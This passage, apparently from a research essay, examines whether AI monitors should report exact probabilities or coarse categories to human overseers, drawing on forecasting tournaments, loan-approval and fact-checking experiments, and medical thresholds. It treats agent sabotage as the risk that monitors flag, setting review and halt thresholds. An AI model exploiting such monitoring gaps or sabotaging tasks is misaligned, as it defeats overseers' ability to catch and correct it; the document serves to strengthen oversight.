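Friedman and colleagues divided the probability scale into seven equal bands and measured the loss of accuracy in each, to check whether the losses came only from near-certain forecasts. If they did, coarse categories might still suit harder questions. The two halves of the scale mirror each other, because a 10% chance that something happens is a 90% chance that it does not.

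| Original forecast | All forecasters, mean loss | All forecasters, median | Superforecasters, mean loss | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14% or 86–100% | 3.4% | −0.5% | 85.8% | 32.2% |
| 15–28% or 72–85% | 4.3% | 3.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| 29–42% or 57–71% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| 43–56% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 1.0% |

Sorting forecasts into categories made superforecasters less accurate in every band, especially at the ends of the probability scale. Forecasters as a whole lost accuracy in every band except those at the ends, where sorting slightly improved their forecasts on the median question. The median improvement there was 7.5% under logarithmic scoring, because that rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

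For superforecasters, the median loss in the end bands was larger under logarithmic scoring (55.0%) than under the Brier score (32.2%), as the theory predicts. The mean loss was smaller under logarithmic scoring (70.4% against 85.8%), but the researchers had first changed every 0% to 1% and every 100% to 99% to avoid infinite penalties, which reduced the rule's largest penalties.

The loss also depended somewhat on how far ahead forecasts were made. In the 2015 version, Friedman and colleagues separated out "lay-ups", forecasts of 5% or less made within two weeks of a question's closing. Without these, the average loss fell from 29.2% to 21.9% with two categories and from 10.8% to 7.6% with three. For forecasts made at least 83 days ahead, the loss was 17.4% with two categories and 6.2% with three. Easy forecasts account for part of the loss, but most of it remains without them.

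Among the lay-ups themselves, the losses were large in proportion but tiny in absolute terms. Superforecasters' median Brier score on them was 0.0002, and even ICD 203's narrow bottom band made it about four times as large. The proportional loss matters for a monitor that watches mostly harmless agents, because almost all its forecasts are lay-ups and its few useful distinctions are between very small probabilities.

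### A monitor whose scores cluster near zero

Suppose a calibrated monitor scores 10,000 transcripts as follows.

| Probability that the transcript is bad | Transcripts | Bad ones expected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9,000 | 9 |
| 1% | 900 | 9 |
| 4% | 100 | 4 |

If ICD 203's bottom band starts at zero, all 10,000 transcripts fall into "almost no chance". Their average probability is 0.22%. If an overseer uses that average for every transcript, the Brier score rises by only 1%, but the logarithmic penalty rises by 13%.

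An overseer who doesn't know the average might read the label as its midpoint, 2.5%, and expect 250 bad transcripts instead of 22. The Brier score rises by 25% and the logarithmic penalty by 141%.

These percentages all understate the harm to decisions. Suppose, as before, that a review costs 1 and prevents a loss of 50 (a threshold of 2%). An overseer who has the exact probabilities reviews the 100 transcripts at 4%, which costs 100 and prevents an expected loss of 200. An overseer who has only the category and its true average reviews nothing and forgoes the net gain of 100. An overseer who uses the category's midpoint reviews all 10,000 transcripts, spending 10,000 to prevent an expected loss of 1,100.

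When a monitor's useful scores are all close to zero, a Brier score that hardly changes after sorting is poor evidence that the categories are safe. Bands of equal width would not work, because the lowest one would contain every useful score. Developers should also check the logarithmic penalty, and they need several narrow categories near zero, with boundaries that depend on the consequences of mistakes.

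### Do the extra digits mean anything?

Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on government intelligence work, asks how a 7-in-10 chance differs from a 6-in-10 chance, other than in how strongly the analyst believes it. If that is the only difference, a precise number makes a gut feeling look like a measurement.

Barack Obama had a similar worry in 2011, when his advisers' estimates of the chance that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan, ranged from 35% to 95%. Friedman and colleagues recount that he wondered whether such numbers "disguised uncertainty". The CIA had at first told him only that there was a "strong possibility" bin Laden was there. When he pressed them to be more explicit, deputy director Michael Morell said 60% and another CIA official said 95%. Obama asked why they differed, and Morell explained that the agency's mistaken estimates of Iraq's weapons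 had made him warier of circumstantial evidence. Asking for numbers revealed uncertainty that the vague phrase had hidden.

Friedman and colleagues looked for the smallest number of equal categories into which forecasts could be sorted without a statistically detectable median loss of accuracy. The average was 6.1 across questions, and 42% of questions needed more than seven. The average superforecaster needed 11.3. A randomly assigned hour of training in probability raised the number of categories a person needed by about 0.65. Education and scores on a numeracy test made no detectable difference, which is evidence against the idea that only Kent's "mathematicians" can use numbers well.

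Lewis (2020), in *Use resilience, instead of imprecision, to communicate uncertainty*, argues that a forecaster who is unsure of an estimate of 37% should still say 37%, and add how far the number might move with more thought. Rounding it to "roughly 40%" discards information and leaves the listener guessing how wide a range "roughly" covers. Lewis also argues against the conclusion that a superforecaster has about eleven distinguishable levels of belief and that anything finer is noise.

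Some tests have found no significant loss when ordinary forecasters' numbers are rounded to the nearest 10 points, or superforecasters' to the nearest 5. Lewis replies that the losses are probably real but too small for the tests to detect. His view fits the formula, which implies that rounding calibrated, evenly spread forecasts to the nearest 10 points raises the Brier score by only about 0.5%, and rounding to the nearest 5 by about 0.1%. A test with a few hundred questions could easily miss effects of that size. Friedman and colleagues similarly acknowledge that people who answered more questions appeared more precise partly because more data can reveal smaller losses.

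Lewis also doubts that people have a fixed set of confidence levels. Someone torn between 10% and 15% who leans towards 10% might reasonably say 12%, and rounding discards that leaning. Nobody can reliably tell a 42% event from a 43% one, but events forecast at 43% may still happen slightly more often than those forecast at 42%.

Rounding errors carry through later calculations. If 12% is rounded to 10%, an expected loss based on it falls by a sixth. Another defense of rounding is that the difference between 10% and 12% is too small to matter, and that a decision that depends on it must be shaky anyway. Lewis answers that such a decision calls for a better estimate. If there is no time to get one, the unrounded number is still the best available.

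This is a sound argument for keeping all the digits in the computation, but a weaker one for displaying them. Rounding evenly spread forecasts to the nearest whole percent worsens the Brier score by only about 0.005%, so an overseer loses almost nothing by seeing 37% instead of 37.4%. An extra digit can matter a great deal, however, when the probability is near zero.

People who give finer numbers tend to be better forecasters. In *Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, a summary of the book, Collins reports that people who stick to multiples of ten are less accurate than those who use multiples of five, who are less accurate than those who use single percentage points. Careful people may be more likely to give finer numbers, so this pattern doesn't show that finer numbers improve accuracy. After Friedman and colleagues controlled for skill and effort, people in their data who avoided multiples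 of ten showed no greater ability to make fine distinctions.

### Rounding or adding noise

Users of forecasting forums have also debated how to measure the precision of a set of forecasts. One method is to round the forecasts and check how the score changes, but critics object that the results are erratic on small samples. If an event forecast at 75% happens, rounding to 80% improves the score and rounding to 70% worsens it, so the measured precision can rise and fall as the categories widen. Very coarse rounding also turns every forecast into 50%, which improves the score of anyone who was doing worse than chance.

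An analyst can also test how precise forecasts are by adding random noise to them instead of sorting them into categories. The analyst converts each forecast to log-odds, shifts it by a random amount, converts it back and scores it, then repeats this many times with larger and larger shifts. The more precise the forecasts are, the less noise it takes to worsen their scores. The shifts are made in log-odds because the same shift moves a 50% forecast by many percentage points and a 1% forecast by only a fraction of a point. The average logarithmic score worsens steadily as the noise grows, but the average Brier score may not. Adding noise takes far more computing than sorting.

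For calibrated forecasts, the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The derivation above works for any change that doesn't depend on the outcome, so both rounding and noise raise the expected Brier score by the average squared distance that the forecasts move. That distance shrinks as the rounding gets finer or the noise gets weaker, but it stays above zero as long as the forecasts move at all, so neither method can identify a natural limit to a monitor's precision. Once someone decides how much loss is acceptable, either method can be used to find how coarse the report may be.

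### Coarsening as a cure for overconfidence

The formula assumes calibrated forecasts. When forecasts are miscalibrated, rounding can improve accuracy, as it did slightly for ordinary forecasters' extreme forecasts. Suppose a monitor assigns a 2% probability of a bad outcome to cases of which 10% turn out bad. Rounding the 2% up to 7%, the category's midpoint, improves the expected Brier score from 0.0964 to 0.0909 because the midpoint happens to be closer to the true rate.

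But recalibration would change the 2% to 10% and lower the score to 0.0900, without merging these cases with others that the monitor rated differently. Coarsening helps an overconfident monitor only where the category midpoints move its probabilities in the right direction, and it does harm elsewhere. It is a reasonable precaution when there are no past cases to learn from, but otherwise a poor substitute for recalibration.

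The way people are asked for a probability may itself make them overconfident. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, by Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, reports survey experiments with national security professionals. When participants estimated probabilities, using numbers magnified their overconfidence, especially among the poorer performers. This is the best evidence for using words instead of numbers, but it concerns the people making the estimates. When participants read estimates, numbers made them less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information.

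### Was rounding a fair test of words?

Rounding to midpoints may overstate how much accuracy is lost by using words. A reader who sees "remote" can guess that most such forecasts are nearer to 0% than to 14%. Friedman and colleagues therefore tried rounding to the average forecast in each category, and their findings held. In the 2015 version, this made the losses smaller for most groups but left them statistically significant. The formula predicts this, because rounding to the average removes the (m − r)² term but leaves the variance within the category.

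The test also understates the loss from using words, because it assumes that every reader knows the official bands and applies them. Choosing midpoints carefully does not account for a misreading like Kennedy's.

A harder objection is that every forecaster in the tournament gave numbers, so the study cannot show how accurate the same people would have been if they had thought in words from the start. The experiments on overconfidence suggest that some would have done better. Friedman and colleagues reply that analysts must already place a judgment on the number line before choosing a term from an official list. They also note that nobody can score the accuracy of a "high confidence" judgment without first deciding whether it means 70% or 90%.

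The objection is weak when a monitor computes a number and software then sorts it into a category, because the study did the same to its forecasts. It does apply if the developer asks the model for a category directly. Dai and Wang found that the choice of scale affected the quality of models' stated confidence, which suggests that asking directly may change the model's judgment rather than only make it coarser.

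The volunteers were also predicting world events an average of 76 days before the questions closed, whereas a monitor judges something that has already happened. Friedman and colleagues expect fine distinctions to be easier to make about the present and the past, so sorting probabilities into categories would lose more accuracy there, but they had no data to test this. A developer can measure the loss for a particular monitor by scoring its labelled cases twice, once with the exact probabilities and once with the categories.

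## Whether overseers decide better with categories or with the full probability

Scoring rules measure how much information a report loses, but an overseer with less information may still decide better if the full probability would have led to a mistake. Experimental results are mixed. Loan specialists made more correct decisions with a yes/no signal than with the AI's exact probability, but fact-checkers did equally well with three levels and with the full range of numbers.

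### How losing information can help

A perfectly rational overseer never decides better with a category than with the exact probability. The overseer can work out which category the probability falls into, and can therefore make any decision that the category would have supported.

Real overseers also have their own opinions, and may combine them poorly with the AI's. Suppose an overseer must stop an agent's action or allow it, and the two mistakes are equally bad, so the overseer should stop any action with a probability of harm above 50%. A calibrated monitor gives 100 actions a 60% probability of harm and another 100 a 95% probability. The overseer skims each transcript and forms a hunch. The monitor's number already accounts for everything in the transcript, so the overseer should ignore the hunch and stop all 200 actions. Instead, the overseer averages the hunch with the monitor's number.

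An overseer with a hunch of 35% averages it with the monitor's probability, gets 47.5% for the first group and 65% for the second, and stops only the second. If the monitor reports only "above 50%", and the overseer knows that such cases average 77.5%, the same averaging gives 56.25%, so the overseer stops both groups.

| Report | Correct on the 60% cases | Correct on the 95% cases | Total out of 200 |
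|---|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 40 (lets them through) | 95 (stops them) | 135 |
| "Above 50%" | 60 (stops them) | 95 (stops them) | 155 |

Grouping makes the borderline cases look stronger. It also makes the clear cases look weaker, which does no harm here because they still look strong enough to stop.

For an overseer with a hunch of 20%, the same category reduces the number of correct decisions from 135 to 45. Given exact numbers, this overseer puts the 95% cases at 57.5% and stops them, but with only the category, the overseer puts every case at 48.75% and lets all 200 actions through. In this example, the category helps overseers whose hunches lie between 22.5% and 40% and harms those whose hunches lie between 5% and 22.5%. It adds 20 correct decisions in the higher range and loses 90 in the lower, so it increases correct decisions overall only if hunches in the higher range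 are more than four and a half times as common.

Braghieri (2026) shows in *Paternalistic Information Design* that, in general, grouping can bring a biased reader to the best possible decisions only if the categories are both "safe" and "lossless". A category is safe if the biased reader takes the right action on seeing it, and lossless if the grouping keeps the full value of the original information. "Above 50%" is lossless in the example because every case in it calls for the same action. It is safe for the overseer with the 35% hunch but not for the one with the 20% hunch. Braghieri also proves that biased reading is hardest to correct in the decisions where information is most valuable.

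### Loan specialists and a yes/no signal

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) tested grouping probabilities into categories in an experiment completed by 149 American loan specialists, who had worked in lending for 12 years on average. Each specialist decided whether to approve 50 real applications to the lender Home Credit, and the researchers knew which applicants had gone on to repay on time. The specialists saw the loan and payment amounts, the applicant's age, income and time in the current job, and three credit scores. They earned ten cents for every correct decision, whether an approval or a denial, so they did best to approve anyone more likely than not to repay on time.

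The researchers trained an AI model on the records of 300,000 Home Credit applicants. The model had access to everything the specialists saw, and their reading of an application added nothing to its prediction. Each specialist made ten decisions in each of five conditions, in random order. In the three yes/no conditions, the message stated only whether the applicant's AI score was above or below a cut point.

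| What the specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.8% |
| Exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Yes/no at 30% | 68.8% |
| Yes/no at 50% | 73.8% |
| Yes/no at 70% | 66.6% |

The signal at 50% outperformed the exact probability by 4 percentage points and having no AI by 6. The exact probability outperformed having no AI by 2 points, but this difference was not statistically significant. The 4-point estimate has a standard error of 1.7 points, so it is compatible with a true advantage anywhere from under 1 point to over 7. It fell to 2.9 points after the researchers allowed for some applications being harder than others.

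Approving everyone would have been right 66% of the time, and always following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. Even with the best report, the specialists were 8 points less accurate than the AI.

The results at 30% and 70% show that replacing a probability with a category does not by itself improve decisions. With the cut point at 70%, a "no" covers both applicants with a 20% chance of repaying and those with a 65% chance, who call for opposite decisions. With the cut point at 30%, a "yes" also groups applicants who should be treated differently. The specialists took the cut point into account, approving "yes" applicants more often when it was higher, but they could not recover the distinction that the category had removed.

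Dreyfuss and Hoong had predicted that a cut point of 50% would work best. They prove that a designer who knew a biased overseer's hunch in every case could always find a two-category report that works better than showing the full probability. Designers seldom know the hunch, so they need one cut point for everyone. The researchers chose the probability at which someone relying on the AI alone would switch from denying to approving.

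In most cases, the specialists also gave their own estimates before seeing the AI's signal. They gave those estimates far too much weight. The yes/no signal with a 50% cutoff brought them closer to the AI when their own estimates were between about 40% and 90%, but outside that range they usually overrode it. Most of the gain came from accepting good applicants they would otherwise have turned down.

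The yes/no signal also saved time. Specialists took 42.6 seconds per application with it, about 3 seconds (7%) less than with the exact probability.

When the specialists were asked at the end which kind of help they would like, 69 chose the exact probability, 45 chose a yes/no signal, and 35 chose no AI. Half of those who had earned the most with a yes/no signal still chose the probability. Ten decisions per condition are too few to establish which report suits a particular person, but the mismatch is a reason to be wary of choosing a report by asking overseers what they like.

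The benefit varied between people. Replacing the exact probability with the yes/no signal at 50% raised men's accuracy by 4.8 points and women's by 1.4. Dreyfuss and Hoong therefore built a statistical model of how each specialist combined the AI's signal with personal judgment, and used it to predict the best cut point for each. The model kept 55% of the specialists at a cut point of 50%, moved 30% to a cut point of 70% and moved 15% to a cut point of 30%. It predicted a further average gain of 2.5 points. The researchers had not yet tested these individual cut points on people, and they fitted the model to at most ten decisions per specialist in each condition.

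### Fact-checkers and a three-level signal

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; revised August 2026) found no such gain from categories. Its analysis is based on a function V(x), the chance that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. A designer who knows V can predict how accurate people will be with any set of categories, without trying each one.

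This works only if people respond solely to the probability that a report conveys, not to its wording. For example, they must be equally accurate when the AI gives a statement a 70% probability of being true and when they learn that the AI's probability is equally likely to be 50% or 90%.

Given that assumption, the shape of V determines the best report. Take two equally large groups of cases, with probabilities x₁ and x₂. If people see the exact probabilities, their accuracy is

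[V(x₁) + V(x₂)] / 2

and if the designer pools the two groups, it is

V((x₁ + x₂) / 2).

V is convex if a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve. When V is convex, its value at the average of several probabilities never exceeds the average of its values at those probabilities, so full disclosure is at least as good as any grouping. V is not convex for the overseer with the 35% hunch. Pooling helped this overseer because V is 40% for the borderline cases and 95% for the clear ones, which averages 67.5%, but it is 77.5% at the midpoint.

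To estimate V for real people, the researchers ran the first stage of their experiment in July 2024. Online, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 factual statements based on Wikipedia, about two thirds of which were true. GPT-4o gave a probability for each statement, and the researchers recalibrated these probabilities. GPT-4o had no internet access, but participants could search the web and reported using outside sources for 64% of the statements.

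People were right 62% of the time when the AI's probability was 50%, 73% when it was 24%, and 79% when it was 81%. Pooling equal numbers of cases at 24% and 81% would give an average probability of 52.5%. People were right only about 63% of the time at that probability, compared with 76% if they saw the two probabilities separately. The whole curve looked convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity.

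In September 2024, for the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged eight statements under each of five policies. Under two of these, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the others.

| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest with the exact probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without case-by-case probabilities | 74.8% | 74.7% |
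| People decide everything with a three-level "stoplight" | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People decide everything with the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |

The predictions come from the first stage, where the figure for the exact probability is what the researchers observed. All five predictions were within 1.6 points of the measured results.

The stoplight sorted the AI's probabilities into three levels, with cut points at 40% and 68%. Its results did not differ significantly from those of full disclosure, and a difference of much more than a point in either direction is unlikely given the data. A cruder comparison, using only the first policy each participant encountered, put the stoplight 2.2 points ahead, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

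Despite the policy's name, participants saw the average probability for the level (24%, 57% or 81%), not a red, yellow or green light or a phrase such as "likely false". The researchers did this to keep the effects of wording out of the comparison. Their result is good evidence that three well-chosen numbers can replace the full range when people make this kind of decision, but it is not evidence that three colours can.

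Sorting forecasts into three equal categories worsened ordinary forecasters' Brier scores by about a tenth, but using three levels did not measurably reduce the fact-checkers' accuracy. This is because pooling loses accuracy only where the curve V bends, and the fact-checkers' curve was close to three straight pieces, one for each level. A true-or-false decision also needs less precision than a forecast, because many different probabilities lead to the same answer.

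The three levels did not save time, however. Participants spent practically as long on each statement as they did with the exact probability.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference is whether people had information the AI lacked. The loan specialists had none, so the right decision was always to follow the AI, and they were more accurate when a report led them to follow it more often. The fact-checkers could look things up, and they were right 62% of the time when GPT-4o did no better than a coin toss. People with useful evidence of their own need to know how strong the AI's evidence is to judge when to rely on their own.

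Agarwal and colleagues checked this explanation on their own data by redefining V as the chance that a person sides with the AI, whether or not the AI is right. This new V was not convex, and the best report for that goal was a two-category signal with the cut point at about 52%, almost the same as the one that worked for the loan specialists. For these participants, full disclosure is therefore better for accuracy and a two-category signal is better for compliance, although the two aims coincide when people cannot improve on the AI's judgement.

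Dreyfuss and Hoong assumed only that a higher AI score never makes people less inclined to approve. The fact-checking paper makes the stronger assumption that only the conveyed probability matters, which Dreyfuss and Hoong argue fails when people and the AI draw on the same information.

The reason is clearest in the extreme case of a person who knows exactly what the AI knows. If the AI reports 50% because that is its probability for each claim, the person can only guess and will be right about half the time. If it reports 50% because it has pooled claims it knows are true with claims it knows are false, the person will get every one right.

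Among the fact-checkers, people's unaided judgments correlated modestly with the AI's, at 0.13 to 0.20. The table's largest error was for people without AI, who did 1.6 points better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were somewhat easier for people too.

The experiments also differed in their participants, who were experienced professionals in one and members of the public in the other. No group took part in both, so it is hard to say how much this difference matters.

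The two experiments also tested different kinds of report. Some of the 4-point gain may come from the wording rather than the grouping, because "Yes, this applicant's AI score is above 50" sounds like a recommendation and "57%" does not. To separate these effects, researchers would have to show loan specialists the average probability on each side of the cut point, as the fact-checking experiment did for its three levels.

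How these results apply to the overseer of an AI agent depends on what the overseer can find out that the monitor could not. An overseer who only rereads the transcript the monitor read is in much the same position as the loan specialists. The exact probability is more useful to an overseer who can ask the engineer whether the agent had permission to delete the files, which is closer to the fact-checkers' position.

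### Under-response to the AI

Both groups would often have done better by giving the AI's probability more weight, and so would radiologists reading chest X-rays. For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues recruited 227 radiologists to assess cases drawn from 324 patients. In some cases the radiologists also saw an AI model's probability that each condition was present. The researchers measured accuracy against the combined opinion of five chest specialists because most of the conditions have no definitive test.

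The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities brought their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. They improved when the AI was confident that a condition was absent, but got worse when it was uncertain, which cancelled out the improvement. With the probabilities, they also took 4% longer per case.

The researchers trace this to two errors. The first is giving the AI too little weight. This error alone cannot make the AI's help harmful, because a radiologist who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer.

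The second error is treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although the AI and the radiologist have looked at the same X-ray. Suppose a shadow on the lung has made the radiologist suspicious and also raised the AI's probability. A radiologist who takes the AI's number as fresh confirmation counts the shadow twice. The radiologist can then overestimate the probability of disease and make a worse decision than they would have made without the AI's prediction.

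The fact-checkers under-responded for a different reason. To compare the two groups, Agarwal and colleagues used a simple model of how people combine the AI's probability with their own evidence:

log-odds of final estimate = b × (log-odds of AI's probability) + c × (log-odds from own evidence)

Both weights are 1 for a rational person whose evidence is independent of the AI's. The estimates for radiologists come from an earlier analysis of the X-ray experiment.

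| | Weight on the AI (b) | Weight on own evidence (c) | Final estimate if the AI gives 90% and own evidence is neutral | Final estimate if own evidence justifies 90% and the AI is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational person | 1 | 1 | 90% | 90% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 64% | 87% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 85% | 97% |

The radiologists gave their own evidence roughly the right weight but heavily discounted the AI's. The fact-checkers trusted the AI almost fully but were overconfident in their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise the fact-checkers' accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their slight distrust of the AI would raise it by 0.1. Efforts to build trust in the AI would therefore help the radiologists much more than the fact-checkers.

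Exaggerating the AI's probabilities to correct for under-response may help only while overseers are unaware of it. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the effect of reporting 100% whenever the AI's true figure was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was at most 32%, with milder distortions in between. Fact-checkers who took these numbers at face value would be right 74.7% of the time, compared with 73.5% for honest numbers. Once they learned what the numbers meant, their accuracy would fall to 73.3%, because the exaggeration would then only remove information. A yes/no signal does not depend on deception; the loan specialists knew the cut point and how the AI performed on either side of it.

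### Leaving the confident cases to the AI

If people make poor use of a confident prediction, the designer can also let the AI decide those cases. The fact-checkers did worse than the AI when it gave a statement a probability of being true below 33% or above 69%, and better than the AI between those values. They also put less effort into the statements on which the AI was more confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI gave it 50%.

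Splitting the work this way gave the highest accuracy of the five policies, 74.9%, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% for people who decided everything with the exact probability. Once the AI had taken the confident cases, showing people the exact probability on the others added 0.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Who decided each case affected accuracy more than whether people saw three levels or the full range.

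The radiology experiment supports the same conclusion. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see the AI's prediction. If radiologists learned to combine the prediction correctly with their own judgment, many more cases would go to a radiologist who sees it.

Better models strengthen the argument for automation. The fact-checking researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, on 5,000 of the statements and combined its probabilities with the V they had measured in 2024. The table gives their estimates, with GPT-4o rescored on the same statements.

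| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide everything with the exact probability | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Best division of work | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases that go to people in the best division | 45.5% | 13.9% |

Leaving every decision to people improved accuracy slightly with GPT-4o, but would lower it by 3.4 points with Sol. Under the best division of decisions between people and Sol, people would still judge roughly one statement in seven. This would raise accuracy only about 0.4 points above Sol's accuracy alone, because most of those statements are near the edge of the range in which people do better.

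These are estimates for people who have never worked with Sol. They assume that a probability from Sol would affect people exactly as the same probability from GPT-4o did. They probably also understate Sol's accuracy, because the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined.

The ranges that suited fact-checking would be dangerous for overseeing AI agents. The researchers counted both kinds of mistake equally, and about a third of the statements were false. If the threshold for human review is 2%, a monitor should alert a person when the probability of sabotage is 30%, but the AI could dismiss that case by itself under the fact-checking rule.

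Some organisations cannot automate decisions at all. Mortgage lenders, for instance, keep people in charge partly because the lender is legally liable for the decision. These organisations still have to choose between showing people categories and showing them the exact probability. A lender or AI developer that already shows people calibrated probabilities can estimate V from its ordinary records by comparing past decisions with what turned out to be true. Where bad cases are rare, gathering enough of them will take a long time.

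## Setting the boundaries between categories

An overseer who can respond to a monitor in three ways needs only three categories, if each cut point is set where the best response changes. For the loan specialists, for example, the cut point that worked best was where approving a loan became a better bet than denying it. The method fails when overseers have different stakes or have information that the monitor lacks.

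### Three responses, three categories

Suppose a monitor scores the actions of an agent that is still running. The overseer can log an action and let the agent carry on, review it, or halt the agent. Sabotage does harm worth 500 if nobody steps in. A review costs 1 in staff time and prevents four fifths of the harm, because reviewers miss some cases and reach others late. Halting prevents all the harm but costs 40 in lost work, whether or not the agent was doing anything wrong. If p is the probability of sabotage, the expected costs are:

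- logging: 500p
- review: 1 + 100p
- halting: 40

Review has a lower expected loss than logging when 1 + 100p < 500p, which means p is above 1/400, or 0.25%. Halting has a lower expected loss than review when 40 < 1 + 100p, which means p is above 39%.

| Probability of sabotage | Logging | Review | Halting | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.5 | 1.1 | 40 | Logging |
| 1% | 5 | 2 | 40 | Review |
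| 30% | 150 | 31 | 40 | Review |
| 60% | 300 | 61 | 40 | Halting |

Three categories with cut points at 0.25% and 39% lead to the same decisions as the exact probabilities. For example, 100 actions at 1% and 100 at 30% all fall in the middle category, with an average probability of 15.5%. An overseer would review them all whether shown the category or the exact probabilities. Using the category's average, the expected cost is 1 + 100 × 0.155 = 16.5 per action. Using the exact probabilities, it is 2 per action in the first group and 31 in the second, which also averages 16.5. Merging the two groups raises the Brier score by 0.021 but changes no decision. The same is true of any mixture within a category, because each response's expected cost either rises linearly with the probability or stays constant, so a group's average cost depends only on its average probability.

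Merging cases from opposite sides of a cut point increases the average loss. If equal numbers of actions at 10% and 60% share a category, their average is 35%, so the overseer reviews them all, at an average loss of 36 per action. With exact numbers, the overseer would review the 10% cases, at a loss of 11 each, and halt the 60% cases, at a loss of 40 each, for an average of 25.5.

ODNI's likelihood bands fit this decision badly because the best response does not change at any of the boundaries between them. The lower threshold, 0.25%, is below the lowest band, and the upper threshold, 39%, is inside "unlikely" (20–45%). An overseer who reads "unlikely" as the middle of its band, 32.5%, will review cases between 39% and 45% when the best response is to halt. ODNI wrote the scale for readers making many kinds of decisions, so this poor fit is not a serious flaw in the scale, but it is a reason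 not to use it for a monitor.

The thresholds depend on estimated costs. If halting costs 60 instead of 40, the upper threshold rises from 39% to 59%. If a review costs 2 instead of 1, the lower threshold doubles to 0.5%. Developers should record their assumed costs beside the thresholds so that someone can revise both.

### Thresholds in medicine

Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, developed a version of this scheme for a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the "testing" threshold, treat without testing above the "test-treatment" threshold, and test in between.

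The thresholds follow from the idea that a test is worth ordering only if its result could change what the doctor does. Suppose treatment does harm H to a healthy patient and brings a benefit B to a sick one. With no test available, the doctor should treat when the odds of disease exceed H/B. The testing threshold is the point from which a positive result would just raise the odds to H/B, and the test-treatment threshold is the point from which a negative result would just lower them to H/B. As *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains, this brings in the test's two likelihood ratios:

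testing threshold (in odds) = (H/B) ÷ (likelihood ratio of a positive result)

test-treatment threshold (in odds) = (H/B) ÷ (likelihood ratio of a negative result)

If the benefit of treatment is nine times the harm, a doctor who has no test should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. A test that detects 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones has likelihood ratios of 9 and 1/9. This puts the thresholds for testing at odds of 1 to 81 and 1 to 1, so the doctor should test when the probability is between about 1.2% and 50%. The range narrows if the test costs money or carries a risk.

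Better tests and better reviewers both widen the range of probabilities in which review is the best choice. If reviews in the sabotage example prevented 90% of the harm instead of 80%, the overseer should review rather than halt until the probability of sabotage reaches 78%. A developer therefore can't set the cut points well without measuring how much harm reviews prevent.

Breast radiologists use a scale with published probabilities, called BI-RADS. Category 3, "probably benign", means a chance of cancer below 2%, according to nmeded's *Breast Imaging Reporting & Data System*, and doctors usually follow it up with further imaging. University of Maryland Medical System's *Understanding Your BI-RADS Report* gives the higher categories and their next steps:

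| Category | Probability of cancer | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| 4A | 2–10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | 10–50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | 50–95% | Biopsy |
| 5 | At least 95% | Biopsy, and possibly a surgical consultation |

Of the cut points at 2%, 10% and 50%, only the one at 2% is an action threshold, because the radiologist recommends a biopsy on both sides of the other two. Those two become useful once the biopsy result arrives. If a benign result is 20 times more likely without cancer than with it, that result lowers a 5% chance of cancer to 0.3%, which is reassuring. It lowers an 80% chance only to 17%, which suggests that the needle may have missed the tumour.

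The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) also adds a check that AI developers could copy. A practice's basic audit now includes what happened to patients first placed in category 3, so the practice can see whether their true rate of cancer is below 2%. Developers could check a monitor in the same way by reading a random sample of the transcripts that overseers merely logged. This takes more work when the cut point is 0.25%. If 0.25% of the logged transcripts were bad, a reader would need to read about 1,200 of them for a 95% chance of finding even one bad transcript.

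### Overseers with different stakes

A second overseer watches agents whose sabotage can cause a loss of only 50. If a review still prevents four fifths of the harm and p is the probability of sabotage, the expected loss is 50p for logging, 1 + 10p for review and 40 for halting. Review is better than logging only when p is above 2.5%, ten times the first overseer's threshold. Halting is never the best choice, because the expected loss from review is at most 11 even when sabotage is certain.

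The first overseer's categories would suit the second one poorly. At 1%, they would prompt a review, which costs 1.1, when logging costs only 0.5. At 50%, they would prompt a halt, which costs 40, when a review costs only 6.

Doctors' thresholds vary in the same way. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat a patient for malaria even when it is not very probable, because delay can kill, but they want to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

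Weather forecasters have studied the problem with the cost-loss model, from which the C/L threshold comes. The meteorologist Allan Murphy did much to develop the model, though its history goes back to the early twentieth century. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, collects ratios that researchers have estimated for real decisions:

| Decision | C/L |
|---|---|
| Loading extra fuel on aircraft | 0.01–0.12 |
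| Protecting orchards | 0.02–0.05 |
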